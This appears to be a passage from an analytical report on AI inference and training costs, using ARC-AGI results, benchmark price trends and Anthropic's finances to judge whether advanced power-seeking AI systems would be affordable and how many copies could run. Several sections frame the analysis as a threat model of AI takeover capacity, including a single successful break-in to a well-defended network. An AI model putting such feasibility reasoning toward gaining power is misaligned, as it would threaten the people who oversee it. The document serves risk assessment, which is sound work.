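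Erol and colleagues used a broader measure, which counts the cost of a human expert for any problem that no model can solve more cheaply. When a model first solves such a problem for less, its price replaces the expert's in the average, so their figures reflect both new abilities and cheaper computation. They fitted a curve of the form a × e^(−bt) + c, where c is a floor on the cost. The part of the cost above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024, both mathematics tests. A halving time of h months gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so these rates are equivalent to 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold declines per year. The total cost falls more slowly because the floor stays constant.

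The WeirdML figure depends on how the line is fitted. Minimising errors in cost gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33-fold fall in cost per year. Minimising errors in time gives 1.7 months, or about 145-fold per year. The two-month figure lies between them.

Newer estimates fall near the top of the 5- to 10-fold range or a little above it. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000%. Output growing 21-fold while spending grew 2.4-fold implies that the cost of a unit of output fell almost 9-fold a year. They based the quality adjustment partly on the prices of models at fixed performance, so this isn't independent confirmation. Roodman and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*,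 estimate a 13-fold fall each year.

A 5- to 10-fold fall per year seems a reasonable central range for the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Denain reaches roughly the same range. Higher estimates mostly rely on token prices, short periods, or scores that models had only recently reached. The evidence is much weaker for long professional tasks, where a threefold fall per year is a sensible cautious estimate.

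### How much progress goes with higher spending

Benchmark scores can rise because models perform better for the same money or because evaluators pay for more expensive models. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by measuring how fast scores rose with and without adjusting for cost.

Among the models with the best GPQA Diamond scores for their cost, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year. At constant cost they rose by 0.68 a year, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. At these rates, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year, or to 66% at constant cost. Higher spending accounted for less of the progress on the other tests, about a fifth in software engineering and 15% in competition mathematics.

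The result for science doesn't hold in every sample. Among the seven models that set record scores on GPQA Diamond, progress was 1.00 a year with or without the adjustment. With so few models, whose dates and costs are closely related, the regression can hardly separate the effect of date from that of cost.

Performance within a fixed budget also improved much more in mathematics than in science. The best score available below a given price levelled off on GPQA Diamond, while on the mathematics test a model costing $0.10 could, within about three months, match a score that had previously cost $1.00.

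### Where the fall comes from

The price of a task is a product:

price per task = tokens per task × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

An improvement in any of the four lowers the price, and simultaneous improvements multiply.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, better hardware alone would take almost nine years to cut the cost of computation tenfold, so it explains only a small part of the recent decline.

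Smaller models need less computation per token. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, including its written reasoning, so the small model doesn't have to discover the methods itself. Another technique, mixture of experts, activates only part of a model for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses 37 billion for each token. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Willison (2026) noted in August that an updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 304 billion parameters, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and ranked above a 428-billion-parameter model from MiniMax.

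The main saving in Denain's example comes from shorter reasoning, which uses fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low effort setting needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost a little over three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year. Shortening an output can also reduce energy use more than proportionally. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes*, found that tokens late in a long output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones.

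Better serving software gets more work out of each chip. A provider can process many users' requests together, let a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once, or store the model's parameters with fewer digits. Yang and Armour found that using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones cut energy use by about a quarter with no measurable loss in scores. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work, though some of that gain may come from chips better suited to inference.

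Competition reduces the markup. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that launched at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a forum post, suggests that cheap open models may also explain the uneven price drops among proprietary models around May 2024.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the effect of competition on prices from that of technical progress. Any company may download these models and sell access to them, so their prices should stay close to cost. Those prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science test and 4.7 on the mathematics test, compared with 5.3 and 11.7 for all models. Competition may therefore explain a large share of the price fall on the mathematics test but little of the fall on the science test.

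One estimate puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year after removing the effect of hardware. It removes that effect by dividing by 1.43, which assumes that the cost of computation falls by 30% a year. If performance per dollar rises by 30% a year instead, the divisor should be 1.3 and the result is closer to 3.5. The limited data is a bigger problem than the divisor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the threefold estimate but calls it "not an ideal estimate" because it relies on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short time.

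These causes differ in how long they can last. A provider that charges ten times its costs can cut its price tenfold only once, because that removes its whole markup. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also lowers costs only once. Improvements in chips, training methods and reasoning can continue for longer, so the threefold rate is a better guide to the distant future than the 11.7-fold rate.

### How long a buyer would have to wait

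If a task costs C₀ today and the cost falls by a constant factor f each year, then after t years it costs C₀ / f^t. Setting this equal to a target cost C₁ and solving for t gives

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(f)

| Starting cost divided by target cost | Threefold a year | Fivefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |

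Denain imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold a year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell threefold a year, it would still be about $5,600 after two years and would take 4.2 years to reach $500.

The target cost depends on how the clause is read. Under reading (b), the target is what people charge for the same work, and the starting gap is the ratio of the system's cost to that price. A system that costs ten times as much as people would reach parity in one to two years at the rates in the table. Under reading (c), the target is the cost at which some actor could afford enough copies. Under both readings, the time to reach the target is measured from when some system can first do the work reliably at a finite price.

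The waiting time depends on the logarithm of f, so even large disagreements about f have a limited effect on it. Epoch AI's extremes of 9 and 900 differ a hundredfold, but for a gap of 1,000 they give waits of 3.1 years and 1 year. Low estimates of f affect the wait more. At 1.7-fold a year, the rate for the lowest band of science scores, a gap of 10 takes 4.3 years to close and a gap of 1,000 takes 13 years.

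The fall may also slow down. Suppose ln(f) itself shrinks continuously at a rate k. Then

t = −(1/k) × ln(1 − k × ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(f))

where f is now the factor at the start. Let the fall begin at tenfold a year and let ln(f) halve every two years, so that the rate is 3.2-fold after two years and 1.8-fold after four. A gap of 10 then closes in 1.2 years and a gap of 100 in 3.4. A gap of 1,000 never closes, because all the future falls together amount to only about 770-fold. Slowing therefore does little harm when a system starts out somewhat too expensive, and a great deal when it starts out far too expensive.

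Premise 1 covers the period up to 2070, so a wait of two to six years would only change whether the clause holds if the first APS systems arrived near the end of that period. The delay would matter much more for a forecast of the next decade.

### Whether the fall carries over to real work

A small model can match a larger one's benchmark score and still be less useful. Denain thinks that heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that below some size a model probably can't be a strong general agent, however it is trained. So part of the measured fall in cost may come from models that pass the old test but fail more often on unfamiliar tasks.

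When people have to check the results, even a modest loss of reliability can outweigh a large price cut. On GDPval's figures, GPT-5 with repeated tries costs about $222 per accepted result, nearly all of it for review. If a model were free to run but its work passed 30% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5, each accepted result would cost $287, or 29% more.

A high score doesn't guarantee useful work from expensive models either. The two models that led Epoch AI's index of general capability in November 2026 were among the six that fell short of its standard for employees. There is not yet an inference cost for work at that level, so no one can measure how fast it falls. The same may be true of much of the work an APS system would have to do.

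Most of the price estimates also come from short questions with known answers. The software test in the study by Gundlach and colleagues is closer to an agent's work, but its estimate has the widest interval. The late-2026 results for Muse Ember on the Intelligence Index, which includes agentic tasks, show that a large drop is possible on a broader mix of work. However, they cover only one company's models over a few months, which is too little evidence to establish a yearly rate.

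The fall may already have slowed. Du's index of how much model quality a dollar buys rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% in the year to late 2025. The index uses token prices and a quality score capped at 100, so it may not capture shorter reasoning or progress near the top of the scale. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 13-fold a year is evidence against a slowdown.

Markups and promotional prices don't affect energy use, so it provides a check on price trends. Yang and Armour measured energy use for 86 open models released between July 2024 and August 2026. They found no detectable trend in energy per benchmark point across the models as a whole, although the best values improved 5- to 32-fold. If those gains cover the full two years, they amount to roughly two- to sixfold a year. Most model configurations were far less efficient than the best, typically using 2.6 to 4.8 times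 as much energy as another that scored at least as well. Falling costs therefore mainly help buyers who know which models are efficient and can switch to them.

The cost of a fixed level of performance can fall quickly even while list prices for flagship models rise. Du found no steady downward trend in flagship token prices, but the flagship tier includes only models priced above $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls to $5 or less drops out of it. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost far more than its predecessor's, which raised the cost of having the best model early, but about two months after Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

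The falling price of inference also does not reduce other costs. In METR's NanoGPT study, free tokens would have reduced the cost of most runs by no more than 30%, because the rest was spent on experiments. If tokens cost T at the start, their price falls f-fold a year, and everything else costs X, the total after t years is T / f^t + X, which never drops below X. Chips for experiments will get cheaper too, but probably at closer to the hardware rate of 1.3-fold a year, and a chip shortage could slow even that decline.

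## High scores reached at very high cost

The first system to reach a new score often costs more to run than almost anyone would pay for the work itself. The best-documented example is o3-preview, an OpenAI model from December 2024, because evaluators have since published more than a year and a half of prices for the same test.

### The o3-preview run

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy and take about 30 seconds on each, on average, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Language models scored far lower, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

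ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results of running o3-preview on 100 unpublished puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, the nonprofit tested the model at two settings, 6 samples per puzzle and 1,024 samples per puzzle.

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
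| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task, at $80 per million tokens | $27 | $4,560 |
| Cost per solved task | $35 | $5,211 |

A sample took about 56,000 tokens in both settings. At $80 per million tokens, each sample cost about $4.50, nearly as much as the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people to solve a whole puzzle. The larger run used about 170 times as many samples (ARC Prize puts the ratio of computation at 172) and solved about 12 more puzzles, at a cost of roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle.

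ARC Prize could only guess how the model used all these tokens. It suggested that o3-preview searches through many possible chains of reasoning, using another model to rate how promising they are, and often backtracks.

The human price is also imprecise. ARC Prize's figure of $5 for 30 seconds of work is equivalent to $600 an hour, though its payments presumably covered more than solving time. At GDPval's average wage of $54 an hour, 30 seconds of work costs 45 cents. The larger run therefore cost about 900 times as much as human work by ARC Prize's figure, and about 10,000 times as much by GDPval's wage.

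### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model had no list price and ARC Prize had to assume one. The assumption has changed twice:

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $50 (implied by the estimate) | About $3,000 |
| March 2025 | About $600, from OpenAI's o1-pro | About $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80, from OpenAI's o3-pro | $4,560 |

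The latest figure, $4,560 per task, is the cost of 5.7 billion tokens at $80 per million ($456,000) divided by 100 tasks. At $600 per million, the same calculation gives $34,200, so the $30,000 in press reports was a rounded figure. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reached a similar figure in March 2025 by multiplying the cost of the six-sample setting, about $200 per task, by 172.

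ARC Prize acknowledged the uncertainty. Its co-founder Mike Knoop told TechCrunch, in a report carried by BusinessGhana, that o1-pro was probably the closer comparison because of the amount of computation involved, but was "still a proxy". The estimate then fell by more than 85%, although nobody had rerun anything.

So the error bar on this cost should have covered at least a factor of ten, and even that would have left out the difference between any list price and what OpenAI paid for the computation. The token count was the reliable part of the report. Anyone who has it can recalculate the cost when a better price appears, which isn't possible with a dollar figure alone.

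Whether an error bar of that size matters depends on the comparison. The six-sample run would have matched the $5 human price if tokens had cost about $15 per million, and the larger run would have matched it at about 9 cents per million. All three assumed prices are well above both thresholds, so ARC Prize's conclusion that o3-preview "wouldn't quite be economical yet" holds at all of them. If people had charged $10,000 per task, the successive estimates would have made the AI look cheaper than people, then more expensive, then cheaper again.

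Smaller conclusions did change. The six-sample run cost $2,680, so it qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. At o1-pro's price it would have cost about $20,000 and failed to qualify. ARC Prize's results table still lists one figure at the old price: $66,772, or $167 per task, for the six-sample setting on a separate set of 400 public puzzles. At $80 per million tokens, the cost is $8,880, or about $22 per task.

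### What happened to the price

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different system from o3-preview. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model was smaller and used less computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. o3-preview had also been trained on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, while OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the released model's scores as 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because the model tended to answer the easier puzzles first.

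For a while, the public could not buy the December 2024 performance at any price. A high score from an unreleased system is evidence of what its developer can do, but the developer may decide not to sell the system.

The price of a comparable score later collapsed:

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
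| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | About 90% (reported) | Under $12 (reported) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The GPT-5 result comes from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro are the least reliable in the table. If they are right, the cost of a score in the high eighties fell about 380-fold in a year, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* calls the gain in efficiency stark. The last row is more reliable because ARC Prize verified the result itself and reports it in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. A cheaper system may exist, but it could save a buyer at most two cents per puzzle.

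The cost fell from $4,560 to $0.02 in just over 19 months, a 228,000-fold drop, or roughly 2,100-fold a year. This rate depends on the starting cost, which is uncertain. The rate is about 1,600-fold a year if the starting cost was $3,000 and about 7,000-fold if it was $30,000.

Even the lowest of these rates is far above the 5- to 10-fold a year that seems typical of benchmarks, and much of the difference comes from the starting point. Drawing 1,024 samples was a very inefficient way to gain 12 points, which left a lot of room to cut costs. The six-sample run is a fairer starting point. DeepSeek's model beats that run's score at a cost 1,340 times lower, or about 88-fold a year.

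Training on similar puzzles probably explains much of the rest. ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that developers can produce millions of training examples by having a model invent and solve new puzzles of this type, then automatically checking the solutions and keeping the successful reasoning. It believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code numbers for ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

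A model trained this way needs less searching for each puzzle, so developers have in effect done once, during training, the work that o3-preview had to repeat every time. They could do the same for other tasks where a program can check the answer, including some hacking and software tasks. No program can check answers this way for military planning or persuasion, so an equally fast fall in cost there would be surprising.

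### The later ARC tests

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, which take people about five minutes each. The models that had done well on the first version scored near zero on the new one.

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 2.9% | $2.52 | $87 |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 9.9% | $0.73 | $7.40 |
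| Best competition entry | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 61.4% | $0.04 | $0.07 |

Here the cost per solved task fell more than a thousandfold in 15 months while the score rose twentyfold. The cost was never very high in absolute terms, since five minutes of a person's time at $54 an hour costs $4.50. The competition entry isn't strictly comparable with the others because it ran on a separate private set of puzzles and its cost is for computing, not tokens.

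*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25%. Faisal doesn't give the entry's cost, but competition rules keep costs low. In June 2026, ARC Prize described the computing budget for such entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score isn't a pass rate, since it depends on how few actions the system needs compared with people. Frontier models scored below 1% at launch. The best verified result on the semi-private games had risen only to 7.78% by July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Then, in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these results for whole runs:

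| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls to the model. The surrounding software mattered even more. With the standard software, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, whereas the adapter preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. At maximum effort, using the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that these two features also greatly improved the results of GPT-5.6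 Sol. Part of a very high cost can therefore come from the test software, and a change of settings can remove that part without any progress in the model.

Astra was still expensive compared with people. ARC Prize designed each game so that a person could finish it within about 20 minutes, which is $18 of work at $54 an hour. At that rate, $18,817 would pay for more than 1,000 games, far more than the benchmark contains. So people could have done the same work for less than it took to get the first near-perfect score that ARC Prize verified on the semi-private games, as was also true of o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-1.

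Later systems have done better, but their costs are harder to find. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard software, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard software with 81.2%. Faisal gives no costs for these results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an earlier system, Tycho, which scored 100% for $2,986 in July. That result is for the public demonstration games, which developers can study in advance, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's $18,817.

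According to its notes, ARC Prize's main leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which means less than $100 per task on a test of 100 tasks. The 1,024-sample run of o3-preview cost far more than that. ARC Prize doesn't seem to apply the limit to every test, since its September post presents Astra's runs of $17,000 and more as leaderboard results. Where the limit does apply, a lack of high scores on the chart doesn't mean that no system can reach them, because the chart leaves out systems that cost more.

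### A proof worth a large bill

People can solve ARC puzzles for a few dollars, so nobody would pay thousands for the answers. But in May 2026 OpenAI obtained a result that people had failed to reach for almost 80 years. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A simple square grid gives about 2n pairs. Before OpenAI's result, the best known construction gave n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

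OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. (The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.) External mathematicians checked the proof. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

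OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation and published the curve. Such a curve is more useful than a single success because dividing the cost of a run by its chance of success gives the expected cost of a solution at each budget. In an invented example, a $1,000 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $10,000 run 20% of the time and a $100,000 run 50% of the time. The expected costs are then $100,000, $50,000 and $200,000, so $10,000 runs are the cheapest way to get a solution. The text of OpenAI's announcement gives no dollar amounts for its curve, so readers can't do this calculation for the real proof.

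They would also need to know about the failures. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and drew the curve for one that it already knew the model could solve. A laboratory that spends $10,000 on each of 200 problems and solves one of them has paid $2 million for the proof, whatever cost the curve for that problem shows. That total excludes the time of the mathematicians who read the attempts.

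Even $2 million might be acceptable. No human team was offering the proof at any price, so there is no human cost to compare it with, and the buyer only has to decide whether the proof is worth more than it costs. It could easily be worth that much to a company that wants to show investors and recruits what its models can do.

Costs are missing for other proofs too. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, but doesn't say what it cost. One earlier result at least gives a sense of scale. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. It sold that model for about $20 per million tokens written, two-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's price. At that rate, a billion written tokens would have cost $20,000. If the proof had needed as many tokens as o3-preview's entire run on 100 puzzles, it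 would have cost about $114,000, which is well within the budget of a university department.

### What an expensive success proves

An expensive success proves that a machine can do the task, at least once and under the conditions of the test. It also proves that somebody could pay for the run, which settles the question of running costs under reading (a), since that reading requires only one buyer who can pay. The uncertainty about token prices doesn't change this, because OpenAI could afford the larger o3-preview run whether it cost $300,000 or $3.4 million.

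Under reading (b), which requires AI to be cheaper than people, the same run clearly failed at the time and could support only a forecast that the cost would fall far enough. ARC Prize made that forecast in its original post, telling readers to expect such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline", and it was right. By July 2026 a score of 89% cost a small fraction of a human's price. If costs had fallen tenfold a year, closing the roughly 900-fold gap would have taken three years, but it took at most 19 months. Nobody could have worked out that speed from the run itself, because a single result gives only a starting cost, and estimating how fast it will fall requires other evidence.

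Reading (c) concerns how many copies someone could keep working. In the 1,024-sample setting, o3-preview cost about $19,800 per hour to run, so $1 billion a year would have kept fewer than six copies running continuously. In the six-sample setting, it would have paid for about 92. A government could have used either number of copies on a few decisive problems, but both are too few to serve as a workforce.

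The geometry result is the better model for a danger that needs only one success, such as a break-in to one well-defended network, and a million-dollar bill is no protection against it. But none of these results shows that a system meets Carlsmith's definition. Solving ARC puzzles and games gives no one power, and R&D World reports ARC Prize's caution that a perfect score on its bounded, predictable games would not prove general intelligence.

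### Signs of a lasting barrier

High initial prices are normal, so they are weak evidence of a lasting barrier. Stronger evidence would be that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score stayed high through several generations of models. It is safer to measure this period in years than in version numbers, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra little more than two months after GPT-6 Astra. At the cautious rate of a threefold fall each year, a task that costs 900 times the human price would take about six years to reach parity. Such a task may therefore be on schedule even if it is still too expensive after two years, but not if its cost has hardly fallen in that time.

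Whether a high cost lasts also depends on what the money was spent on. Most of o3-preview's cost came from repeated sampling, which falls as models improve because a better model needs fewer tries. The costs of laboratory experiments and expert review don't fall in this way, so if they made up most of the cost of a success, that cost would be much more likely to remain a barrier.

Evaluators would have to use fresh tasks, because prices could fall on familiar types of puzzle while a barrier remained everywhere else. ARC Prize's successive tests help somewhat. Existing models scored almost nothing on each new version, but scores recovered within about 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and six on ARC-AGI-3. The cost has already collapsed on the first two versions. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are too recent to show a trend, but they provide a baseline for testing one. If the cost falls threefold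 a year, Astra's $18,817 result should cost about $2,100 by September 2028. If the cheapest run with that score on those games still costs more than $10,000 then, the price will have fallen by less than half in two years, which would be much stronger evidence of a lasting barrier than the ARC tests have provided so far.

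## From the cost of a task to the cost of building and running a whole system

Evaluators measure the cost of a task after a developer has paid to build the model, at the provider's chosen price, and on a scale that hardly strains the supply of chips. Their tasks are also shorter and easier to check than most of what an APS system would do. Accounting for these differences can make the feasibility clause more or less likely to hold.

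### Paying to build it

A developer pays for training once, however many tasks the model later performs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The computation used in training grows faster, at fivefold a year, but costs don't keep pace because each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance every year. Epoch AI noted in March 2026 that final training runs make up less than half of what developers spend on computing for research and development, so the full computing bill for a new model is more than twice the cost of its final run.

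If building a system costs F, running it costs c per task and it performs n tasks, then

full cost per task = c + F/n

Suppose F is $10 billion. The figure is invented but plausible, since Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's computing and infrastructure expense, for all purposes, at $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. F adds $10,000 to the cost of each task if it is spread over a million tasks, and $10 if it is spread over a billion.

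A system that competes with people on price recovers its building cost F once the number of tasks n exceeds F/(W − c), where W is the human price per task and c is the system's cost per task. If W is $360, about the average in GDPval, and c is $100 including review, breaking even takes 38 million tasks, or a year's work for about 130,000 people. If F grew 3.5-fold a year for three more years, it would reach about $430 billion, and breaking even would take a year's work for 5.6 million people. An AI system could sell that much work only if it were useful across much of the economy.

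The training cost, F, matters less once the developer has spent it. The owner gains by running any task that costs less than it is worth, even if those gains never add up to the cost of training. Cheap inference is therefore good evidence that people would use a finished system widely, but not that anyone could afford to build one.

Under reading (a), which requires only one actor able to pay, the growth rate roughly limits how many more years of scaling are affordable. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the largest data-centre companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. A $10 billion system is well within that. After four years of 3.5-fold annual growth, the price of a system would be $1.5 trillion, more than those companies together expect to invest in 2027. So if APS systems need only slightly more training than today's models, the building cost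 is no obstacle, but if they need four or five more years of the same growth, it could make them unaffordable.

Money is already somewhat tight. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. But Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing.

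### Price and the provider's own cost

Task costs usually come from list prices, and Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale gives the best public evidence on how much these prices differ from the provider's own costs. The figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and from Sacra. The second-quarter computing expense is calculated from Sacra's ratio.

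| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure expense | About $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue divided by that expense | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The operating loss might suggest that Anthropic sells its models for less than they cost to run. It doesn't show this, because operating expenses also include salaries, research and about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, the company made an operating profit of almost $2.5 billion. (The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less relevant, since most of it reflects the rising value of notes that convert into shares.)

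The computing expense is more informative. It covers research and training as well as customers' requests, so serving customers cost at most $9.9 billion in computing, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. On average, customers therefore paid at least 1.72 times the cost of the computing they used. Subscriptions complicate the comparison because heavy users can use more computing than their monthly fee covers. But usage-based sales alone brought in $26.3 billion over nine months, 1.4 times the company's total computing expense for the period. Since some customers get discounts, list prices must be even higher relative to cost.

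A developer running its own model pays less per task than evaluation reports imply, probably by a third or more, which favours the claim that advanced AI systems are financially feasible. The gap could be much larger, but the filing does not show how much computing went to research.

These totals also don't break out the profit on any one model, so Anthropic could be selling its best model at a loss and covering the loss with others. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to computing expense does not establish a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after all the direct costs of serving customers. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that margin at about 44% for the second quarter. All computing took only 48% of revenue in that quarter, so the estimate can be right only if other direct costs took at least another 8% of revenue.

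The filing also lists $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about half falls due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Of the total, $213.8 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic can cancel or that depend on conditions not yet met. The total covers research, customers' use and the company's own use over almost two decades, so it is not the price of an AI system. The $69.8 billion due in the first year is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plan depends on further growth.

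Some of these contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. If demand were lower than expected, an idle chip would cost the company almost as much as a busy one, so the company would have reason to accept any price that covered the small extra expense of running the chip. Such prices would make AI look affordable but wouldn't cover the cost of building more capacity.

### How many copies could run at once

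In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's hardware could support, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits the production of AI chips, for 2025 through 2027 to calculate the number of processors equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that manufacturers could make. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each processor could run at the same time.

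The number of agents depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so even 30 million agents would work as many hours as about 126 million full-time employees. These figures are upper limits because they assume that all the hardware is used to run agents and none to train models. Li and Bye also note that delays in building data centres could postpone the hardware's use.

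No single actor controls all this hardware, so reading (c), which requires enough copies to rival a large human organisation, needs an estimate for one company. Suppose Anthropic stopped serving customers and used the same computing for its own agents. At the third-quarter rate, customers were buying $68 billion of it a year. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 cost about $11 for each hour it ran, and at that price

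N = $68 billion / ($11 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 700,000 agents

A higher hourly price may be more realistic. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If that range refers to Fable 5, it implies about $50 per agent-hour, which would reduce the estimate to 155,000 agents. They would still work as many hours as 650,000 full-time employees. If an APS system cost a hundred times as much per hour, 1,550 to 7,000 copies could run, enough for a large research institute but too few to replace a nation's civil service.

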